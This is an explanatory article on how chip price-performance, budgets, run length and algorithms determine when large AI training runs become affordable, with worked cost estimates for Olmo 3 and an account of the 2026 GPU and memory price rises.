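# How hardware growth rates determine when large AI training runs become affordable

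## What makes a training run feasible?

A training run is the computation that adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs its task well. For the large language models behind chatbots, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of a text, and the biggest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A run becomes feasible when someone is willing to pay what it costs. When that happens depends on how fast chips improve per dollar, how fast budgets grow, how long a run can last, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. It also depends on whether there is enough text, or a substitute for it, to train on.

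Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Some papers measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

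### Counting the operations

Two quantities are enough to estimate the training compute of a language model. One is the number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The other is D, the number of tokens that the model reads during training; a token is a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the approximation that most later work uses:

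C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. In the forward pass, which computes the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, for 2 operations. The backward pass works out how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed slightly. This takes two calculations in every layer, at 2 operations per parameter each, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. One calculation gives the sensitivity of the error to the layer's inputs, which is needed to correct the layer before it, and the other gives the sensitivity to the layer's own parameters. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, sets out the two calculations separately. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020),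 the paper that introduced GPT-3, also reaches 6, by tripling the 2 operations of the forward pass.

The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the text the model has in view gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it is small when the text's length in tokens is well below twelve times the model's internal width. In the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention used about 2% of the total compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text (its corpus).

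Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction. Such a model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them, so N has to be the active count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute thirtyfold.

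### What a dollar buys

Money enters through an identity:

training compute = money spent on the run × FLOP obtained per dollar

It is true by definition. It is useful because the two factors move for different reasons: budgets depend on investors and managers, FLOP per dollar on chips and engineering. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat FLOP per dollar as a function that turns an investment into a budget of operations, and they keep it apart from algorithmic efficiency, which turns a budget of operations into model performance. By their account, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper computing contributed to that fall by raising the number of FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic progress contributed by lowering the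 number of FLOP that the job needs. (Training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since some base year is called effective compute.)

For someone who owns the chips, FLOP per dollar splits further:

FLOP per dollar = peak chip speed per dollar × utilisation × write-off time

Price-performance is a chip's peak speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. For machine-learning chips, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. The write-off time is the period, in seconds, over which the owner spreads the purchase price. The owner also pays for electricity. A renter pays by the hour, and the rent already covers the write-off, so the computation a renter gets per dollar is peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds ÷ hourly rent.

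No training run reaches its chips' peak speed. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) lists the usual causes as limited memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead, and cites a utilisation of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on Nvidia H100s. The H100 is the field's common yardstick, and analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia gives its peak as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 × 10¹² in practice, or 56%, on a cluster of 128. The Beam developers used Nvidia's newer B300, which has a peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s. They reached 21% of that in steady running and 18%, or 405 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, once they counted the slow periods after restarts. This average is lower than the *Deep Ignorance* figure for the older H100. The models and clusters differed too much for a fair comparison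 of the chips, but a buyer who had compared only peak speeds would have expected a B300 to do more than twice the work of an H100.

The write-off time is the least certain of the three numbers because it is a guess about the future. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a dispute between companies that favour a long period and others that favour about three years. Moving from three years to six doubles the calculated FLOP per dollar, even though the chip is the same. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, tied the loss of value to the pace of hardware progress, so that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Rents in 2026 suggest a longer life. Figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, put them 9% to 143% above what a straight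 six-year write-off would imply. But GPUs were scarce in 2026, as the title of SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* indicates, and rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what a chip will earn in its sixth year.

### One run, worked through

The Allen Institute for AI publishes almost everything about its Olmo models, so they are good material for checking the arithmetic. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Its main pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens on H100s at a reported utilisation of 41%, and they price an H100 at $2 an hour. From those figures:

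- Training compute: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Speed per chip: 0.41 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 405 × 10¹² FLOP/s
- Chip-hours: compute ÷ speed ÷ 3,600 ≈ 720,000
- Time on 1,024 chips: about 29 days
- Cost at $2 an hour: about $1.4 million

The phase actually took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. That is 977,000 chip-hours, or $1.95 million at the same rent, so the estimate was about a quarter too low. Ettinger and colleagues note that their durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems. Utilisation averaged 30% over the whole phase rather than 41%, and each dollar paid for 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The later stages of training, including repeated trials and evaluations, brought the total to about 56 days and $2.75 million.

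The $2 hourly rate was a round market figure, not a billed price, and it is now out of date. According to the Russian report, H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the Olmo phase would cost $2.7 million, and a dollar would buy 27% fewer FLOP from the same chip than at $2.

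*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a run of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP that took about 250,000 chip-hours, almost all of them on A100s, the generation before the H100. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, that is 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per euro, around a fifth of the Olmo figure per dollar, at nominally the same hourly price. The A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, and average utilisation was only 21%. Back-of-envelope estimates often assume 40%. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) does so for a model with 4 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, and estimates a cost of about $26,000 with A100s at $1.50 an hour. Judging by the Olmo and EngGPT2 runs, such estimates are probably too low.

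### The run, the cluster and the programme

Buying the hardware for a large training run costs far more than the share of its value that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run used up $40 million in hardware value and electricity. A three-month run on machines written off over five years gives a similar ratio, since it uses up a twentieth of their price. The chips alone are only about half of what a builder pays. A complete server costs roughly 1.64 times its chips, the network between servers adds another 23%, and the estimates still leave out the data centre. Calculating run costs from rental prices gave figures about twice as high, on average, as the write-off method, probably because frontier developers own their chips or have private deals below the public rates.

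A developer who can rent chips only has to pay for the training run itself. If a run needs more chips than any provider can rent out, someone must first finance the whole cluster, and they will do so only if it can be used for other work afterwards.

The final run is also a small part of the computing that goes into a model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 1.49 million GPU-hours for all the final runs of the Olmo 3 family and 6.85 million for development, which covered failed runs, trial settings and comparisons of data mixtures. The total was 5.6 times the final runs alone. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a multiple between 1.2 and 4 for earlier models. Olmo comes from a research institute and might be unusual, but Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate from financial disclosures that final runs took only 10–23% of research computing budgets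 at three major AI companies. A programme with $100 million for computing can therefore put roughly $10–25 million into the run that produces the model. Salaries are extra, and research staff made up 29–49% of the full cost of the four models Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

### Learning from text, and learning from one's own output

A model can train "on its own signal" in two different senses. In self-supervised learning, the program hides the next token of a text, the model predicts it, and the program compares the prediction with the actual token, so no human has to label anything. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 20.3 million web documents, about 23 billion tokens, which they gathered by following links from the forum Reddit. They kept only links with at least three points from users, so votes helped to select the pages, but nobody annotated them.

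In self-training, by contrast, a model produces the labels, text or solutions, a filter usually discards the bad ones, and a model then trains on the rest. One form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Olmo 3 used both kinds of training, starting with pretraining on natural text and adding synthetic worked solutions and reinforcement learning in later stages.

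The compute rule changes for self-training because the model has to write each token before it can learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass for writing, another through a reference copy of the model, and the usual training computation, for a total of 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 operations per parameter per token. Idle chips can add further expense. Morrison and colleagues found that in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips assigned to training stood idle about 75% of the time while others were still generating attempts.

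Self-supervised learning made it worthwhile to buy compute in large amounts. When people had to label every example, corpora ran to millions of examples, and a developer with ten times the compute had little use for it. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows, so a bigger model alone does not help for long. On their fit, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Without labels, the usable corpus could grow to trillions of tokens. *UberWeb* lists models in the Qwen3 series at 36 trillion, which would take a person labelling one token a second more than a million years. Kaplan and colleagues' fit also implies that, with plentiful data and a well-chosen model size, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the model's prediction error by about 11%, a small gain that held over many orders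 of magnitude.

The binding constraint on a training run is the input that would improve results most per dollar if increased, given the current supply of the other inputs. When every training example needed a label, the constraint was often labels. When models could train on plentiful raw text, it became compute. It can change again if training compute outgrows the supply of text. Self-training blurs the distinction between compute and data because it uses compute to produce data.

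### Affordable, possible, and actually run

The cost identity does not depend on how many chips work at once. The 977,000 chip-hours of Olmo's main phase would cost the same on one H100 as on a thousand, but one H100 would take 111 years. A run is physically possible only if enough chips are available at the same time, in one network with enough power, to finish it in a tolerable time. A sufficient budget does not always guarantee this. Cottier and colleagues calculated that energy was only 2–6% of development costs, but they name power supply as a possible bottleneck because of regulation and logistics. SemiAnalysis describes a rush to rent chips from cloud providers in 2026 that pushed H100 rents up by 40%. In such a market, a developer may have the budget for a cluster but find none to rent.

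A run that is affordable and possible may still never happen, because the same chips can also do experiments or serve customers, and someone has to choose the run over those uses. A run may also stop early. The schedule for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.93 trillion tokens, but the team ended it at 5.5 trillion. A projection from price-performance and budgets gives the year a run becomes affordable, which can be well before anyone trains the model.

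## How fast does computing power per dollar improve?

Published estimates of the growth in price-performance range from about 26% to 49% a year. After five years, a dollar buys about three times as much computing speed at the low rate and more than seven times as much at the high rate. The estimates differ mainly because the studies use different chips, kinds of arithmetic and prices.

### The main measurements

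In 2022 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI training. Epoch divided each chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 33% growth a year. Doubling took 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable machine-learning models, and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month.

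Epoch trusted the overall figure more than the one for machine learning. The machine learning estimate used only 26 chips, so it was imprecise (the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years). Laboratories may also have moved to better GPUs over the period, which would steepen the trend even if no chip improved any faster.

All three rates were slower than Moore's law, the observation that transistor density on a chip doubles about every two years. The comparison is loose because Moore's law describes transistor density, not prices. Under Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, GPUs become 25 times faster every five years. The improvement in Epoch's data was much slower than that.

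*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 datacentre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Its price analysis leaves out about a third of them for lack of reliable prices. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year and release prices grew 15%, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year. In 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew 31% a year.

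Both studies count each chip model once, however many units the maker sold. A newer series from Epoch AI weights 24 chips by their quarterly sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it takes the combined peak speed of all units sold and divides it by the total buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. This average speed per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, also reports 49%, with a doubling time of 1.7 years, but it uses the same series, so it isn't independent evidence.

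| Measurement | Chips and years | Speed counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 470, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 26, same period | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, best of each month | 57, same period | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
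| Del Sozzo and colleagues | same | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, weighted by sales | 24, 2023–2025 | all formats, adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

The growth behind the 49% figure was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled yearly as buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Blackwell's share of spending rose from about a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly four-fifths a year later. The estimate is fragile because the trend line spans only one such switch. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, and between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when the switch was mostly over, average price-performance rose by only 2–3%. The next generation will presumably bring another jump, but twelve quarters of data are too few to show how often such jumps happen.

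### What counts as speed

Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise, but a chip can process more of them at once, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic well, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and shorter ones. Nvidia also added tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about ten times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

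A study's growth rate depends on how it treats that tenfold jump. If it fits separate trend lines to ordinary arithmetic and tensor cores, neither slope includes the jump. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives Epoch's figure for growth in 16-bit speed as 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. They attribute much of the difference to putting both kinds of unit on one line, which they did because the two compete for the same space on the chip. Epoch's sample was also more mixed, with many chips that few AI developers use. The gap is smaller per dollar, at 41% for Del Sozzo and colleagues and 30% for Epoch.

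Epoch's sales-weighted series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so 1,000 operations on 16-bit numbers count as much as 2,000 on 8-bit ones. This is fair as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. On Nvidia's B300, however, going from 8 bits to 4 more than triples the speed, from 4,500 trillion operations a second to 14,000 trillion, which raises the chip's score from 36,000 to 56,000. The B300 is 3.5 times as powerful as an H100 if judged by its 4-bit speed, but 2.3 times as powerful at 16 bits. The GB300, from the same Blackwell Ultra line, scores about a third more per dollar in Epoch's series than the GB200 before it, although the two hardly differ at 16 bits. The GB300 also accounted for over half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the 49% therefore probably comes from faster 4-bit operations, which are of no use to a developer who trains in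 8 or 16 bits.

All these figures are for peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's published peaks assume a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Real runs reach only a share of the peak, which affects the growth rate only if that share changes. It may be falling, because the speed at which memory supplies data to the chip has grown more slowly than the chip's arithmetic speed.

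### Arithmetic has outrun memory

A GPU keeps most of a model's parameters and intermediate results in separate memory chips beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can pass between those chips and the processor each second. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, bandwidth grew 23% a year while 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 62%. Arithmetic speed could grow faster because smaller transistors and shorter number formats let designers fit more arithmetic circuits into the same area of silicon. Bandwidth depends on the width of the connection to the memory and on the memory standard, and neither improves just because the processor's transistors shrink.

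Nvidia's P100, from 2016, could do about 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch 732 billion bytes a second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program had to do 26 operations for every byte it fetched. That ratio has grown by about 32% a year, so a program on a 2025 chip would need to do roughly 300.

Most of the work in training can meet this requirement. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the forward pass does two operations with it for each token, so a batch of 300 tokens yields 300 operations per byte. Real batches are far larger. But some steps, such as rescaling results between layers or updating the parameters, do only a few operations on each number. Memory speed limits these steps, however fast the arithmetic is.

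Suppose a run spends 80% of its time on arithmetic and 20% waiting for memory. After five years at the rates above, arithmetic is 11 times faster and memory 2.8 times. The run is then only 7 times faster, and it spends half its time waiting for memory. Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by merging steps, so that numbers stay on the chip between operations. Generating text is harder to speed up because the model writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters again for each one, unless it is writing many texts at once. Self-training involves a lot of generation, so slow memory limits it more than pretraining.

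Memory bandwidth has improved even more slowly per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% a year, doubling about every nine years, because the GPUs with the fastest memory also cost more. A job whose speed depends entirely on memory bandwidth has therefore gained very little from the rapid growth in FLOP/s per dollar.

### What counts as price

Nvidia seldom publishes an official retail price for its best datacentre GPUs. Large customers negotiate, often for thousands of chips and special configurations, so the "release prices" that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected are partly notional. Epoch's sales-weighted series relies on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values. In that series, the H100's price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but every other chip stays at one price throughout. This method misses discounts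 and any price rise after a chip's launch.

Sellers' profits make comparisons between companies even harder. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Google did not sell TPUs directly in that period, so Epoch AI valued them at what Google paid its manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80%, which implies a selling price near $32,000. If Epoch AI had also valued Blackwell chips at production cost, the GB200 would have delivered about 9 times the H100's performance per dollar instead of 1.8 times, overtaking the TPU. This comparison is rough because Google's cost includes its partners' profits, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia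 probably earns a lower margin on complete systems than on single chips. Google gets the low TPU cost for its own training runs, but customers who rent TPUs also pay Google's margin.

Adjusting for inflation raises the measured growth because older chips cost more in today's dollars. Epoch's estimate falls from 49% to 45% in nominal dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices, and a similar inflation adjustment would raise their estimate from 41% to about 45%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts with the US consumer price index because no comprehensive index exists for AI goods and because consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought. A projection can use either nominal or inflation-adjusted dollars, as long as the budget and the chip prices use the same kind.

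Some of a datacentre's costs besides chips, including cooling and power supply, depend on electrical power. For the best Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, faster than speed per dollar, so these costs may have fallen faster than the cost of chips. The costs of servers and networks may not follow the same trend. None of the three studies measured a trend for whole datacentres, and it could be faster or slower than the trend for chips.

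### Where the gains come from

In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in computing speed over the previous eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of 4. Another factor of 2 comes from sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, a condition many models do not meet. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%. The B200 also combines two pieces of silicon in one package, which accounts for a further factor of 2. Most of the remaining gain comes from tensor cores and from more and faster transistors.

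Much of this improvement cannot be repeated. Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more before reaching a single bit, and a model may stop learning well before that. Specialisation is also limited. Tensor cores moved chip area from general work to the multiplications that neural networks need, and designers can convert the same area only once. Nvidia has already removed most of the B300's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI does not.

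Nvidia could keep adding silicon to each package, and it has a reason to, since its largest chips were already close to the maximum size lithography machines can print. More silicon makes a package faster but also more expensive to make, so it improves price-performance only to the extent that it saves money on defective parts, connections or housing.

Transistor density is the only source of improvement that has lasted for decades, though it has slowed recently. Epoch AI estimates that raw speed, before the extra gains from tensor cores and lower-precision numbers, grew about 20% a year. If nothing replaces those one-off gains, growth in price-performance could fall towards that rate, or below it if chips keep getting more expensive. New one-off gains may well appear, as tensor cores did in 2017. A cut in Nvidia's profit margin could also improve price-performance, though only once. If competition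 reduced the margin from 80% to 50%, a B200 would cost about $13,000 and a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computing.

For a projection of several years, 30–40% a year looks safer than 49%. The higher figure is based on three years that included one unusually large improvement between hardware generations, and it includes gains from 4-bit arithmetic, which a training run may not use.

### Why computing became dearer in 2026

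Epoch's sales-weighted series ends with 2025. In 2026 chips continued to improve, but the price of renting one rose. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month, and its index price for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable reports price increases between January and October of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, which suggests that much of the shortage was in memory.

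Posted prices moved the same way. IntuitionLabs found in October that the cloud provider Lambda listed H100s at $3.99 an hour, up from $2.99 in 2025. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, shows the median price for the newest chips rising from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise occurred because some of the most expensive chips in the group were not on sale in 2024. The median for the oldest group, from before 2020, fell from $1.77 to $1.06, so the shortage did not keep prices up for every old chip.

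For renters, these increases may have wiped out most of Blackwell's advantage. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an hour on a Blackwell chip cost $2.75 early in the year and $4.08 two months later. If $2.75 was close to the January price, a 120% rise would put the B200 at about $6 an hour by October. That is 2.2 times the $2.74 EconoTimes gives for the H100, and the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits. By this rough estimate, a renter who switched from the H100 to the B200 got hardly any more peak speed per dollar.

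Memory prices rose much faster than rents. Contract prices for conventional DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, went up 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce forecast another 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026, and its figures for the next two quarters were about 80% and 40%, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). If the first-quarter forecast was right, prices rose roughly sevenfold in a year. Revenue figures support a rise on that scale, since the industry's revenue went from $54 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $193 billion in the third quarter of 2026, far more than extra output could explain. In October 2025, TrendForce had expected prices to rise only 18–23% that quarter, according to Evertiq's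 *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025).

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of DRAM. Memory makers use the same production capacity for HBM and ordinary server memory and favour whichever is more profitable, so a shortage of one spreads to the other. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at 13–14%.

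Higher component costs explain only part of the rise in rents. HBM accounts for $2,900 of the $6,400 that a B200 costs to make. If HBM doubled in price, Nvidia could absorb the increase and still keep a margin of about 70%. Limits on how many chips manufacturers could make probably mattered more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. Spare processor capacity therefore did little to increase the supply of AI chips.

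According to SemiAnalysis, responses to the shortage then made it worse. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud operators decided that new clusters would no longer earn enough, so they delayed or dropped them. The chips meant for those clusters never reached the rental market, rents rose further, and other operators rushed to buy hardware before the next price increase. AI labs also renewed their contracts for old H100s, which kept those chips off the market too.

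Better chips reduce the cost of producing a FLOP. In a shortage, however, rental prices depend on what customers will pay for the available hours, and they will pay more for an hour on a better chip. When demand grows faster than supply, the price of a FLOP can rise while the cost of producing it falls. Even the purchase price of an unchanged chip can rise. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026, so its performance per dollar fell by almost half.

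A shortage of memory may also affect the design of future chips. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more GPUs. More GPUs would ease the shortage of computing power, but each could hold less of a large model.

Memory price increases were slowing by the end of 2026. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter for conventional DRAM, and 15–20% with HBM included. Long-term agreements capped the price of nearly half of all purchases, and makers of phones and PCs could hardly pay more. TrendForce still expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

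## How do you work out the year in which a run becomes affordable?

If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows 40% a year, it takes almost fourteen years to rise a hundredfold. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing a hundredfold about every three years, because developers have also spent more and run their chips for longer. An estimate of the date of a future run has to take all these rates into account.

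### The waiting-time formula

Suppose the largest run that anyone can afford today uses C₀ FLOP, and the run in question needs C₁. Price-performance, budgets and run length each raise the affordable compute by some growth factor a year. The factors multiply, so after t years the affordable compute is

C₀ × (g₁ × g₂ × …)ᵗ

The run becomes affordable when this equals C₁. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

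t = ln(C₁ ÷ C₀) ÷ (ln g₁ + ln g₂ + …)

The logarithms turn a product of growth factors into a sum, so each rate adds a term to the denominator and shortens the wait. For a run 100 times today's largest, the numerator is ln 100, or 4.61. If only chips improve, at 1.4x a year, the denominator is 0.34 and the wait is 13.7 years. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016. If budgets also grow at that rate, the denominator rises to 1.21 and the wait falls to 3.8 years.

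| What grows, per year | Combined factor | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance 1.4x | 1.4x | 13.7 years |
| Price-performance 1.49x | 1.49x | 11.5 years |
| Price-performance 1.4x, budgets 2.4x | 3.4x | 3.8 years |
| Price-performance 1.4x, budgets 2.4x, run length 1.4x | 4.7x | 3.0 years |
| Price-performance 1.4x, budgets 2.4x, algorithms 3x (for a fixed capability) | 10.1x | 2.0 years |

The first and third rows involve very different amounts of money. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the Olmo 3 run's 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that much compute costs about $0.9 billion, and 100 times as much costs $93 billion. With hardware progress alone, the developer waits 13.7 years until the larger run also costs $0.9 billion. With growing budgets, the wait is only 3.8 years, but a dollar then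 buys just 3.6 times as much compute as today, so the larger run costs about $26 billion, or 28 times as much as the Grok 4-sized run costs today.

The row with run length can mislead, depending on what "budget" means. If it means the money spent on hardware, run length is a separate factor, because a cluster that runs 40% longer does 40% more computing on the same chips. But Cottier and colleagues' 2.4x is the growth in the value that a run uses up, which they calculated from chip-hours. Chip-hours already increase when a run lasts longer, so multiplying the 2.4x by run length counts the extra hours twice.

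The 3.0-year estimate is defensible only if 2.4x is the annual growth in spending on hardware purchases. That rate is close to the 2.5x a year that Cottier and colleagues found for the purchase cost of the hardware behind frontier models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI clusters grew more slowly, at 1.9x a year. If spending on purchases grows 1.9x a year, and run length and price-performance each grow 1.4x, the wait is 3.5 years.

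### Which rate matters most

Raising any growth factor by a tenth adds the same amount to the denominator. Budget growth still matters most, because budgets have grown fastest and could stop growing. It accounts for 72% of the denominator behind the 3.8-year figure.

If budgets grow 2.4x a year, the wait is 4.2 years with the lowest estimate of price-performance growth, 1.26x a year, and 3.6 years with the highest, 1.49x. If price-performance instead grows 1.4x a year and budget growth varies across Cottier and colleagues' 90% interval for cost growth, the range is wider, from 4.5 years at 2.0x to 3.3 years at 2.9x. If budgets stop growing, the wait goes back to 13.7 years. If budgets keep growing 2.4x a year but a dollar buys no more computing than before, as was roughly the case for people renting chips in 2026, the wait is 5.3 years.

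An error in the size of the run matters less. If the run needs twice the compute expected, it becomes affordable two years later when only chips improve, and about seven months later when budgets also grow 2.4x a year.

The formula assumes steady growth, but chips improve in jumps and one investor can suddenly multiply a budget. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive also combined hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and it had the same problem.

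### How fast training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.5x a year, doubling about every 20 months. That was close to Moore's law, so the growth came mostly from better chips. After 2010, when neural networks with many layers began to succeed, training compute grew about 4x a year, doubling about every six months.

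Around the end of 2015, large companies began training models that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to 16 of these models and found that compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1). They had picked the models by judgement and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards, and they warn that the slowdown may be noise.

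Two earlier estimates show how misleading a short series can be. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, based on 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. A hundredfold increase takes less than two years on the first trend and more than thirteen on the second. Both analyses assumed a single trend. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its time, so it probably made the first trend steeper because it came near the end of the series, and it made the second flatter because it was the starting point.

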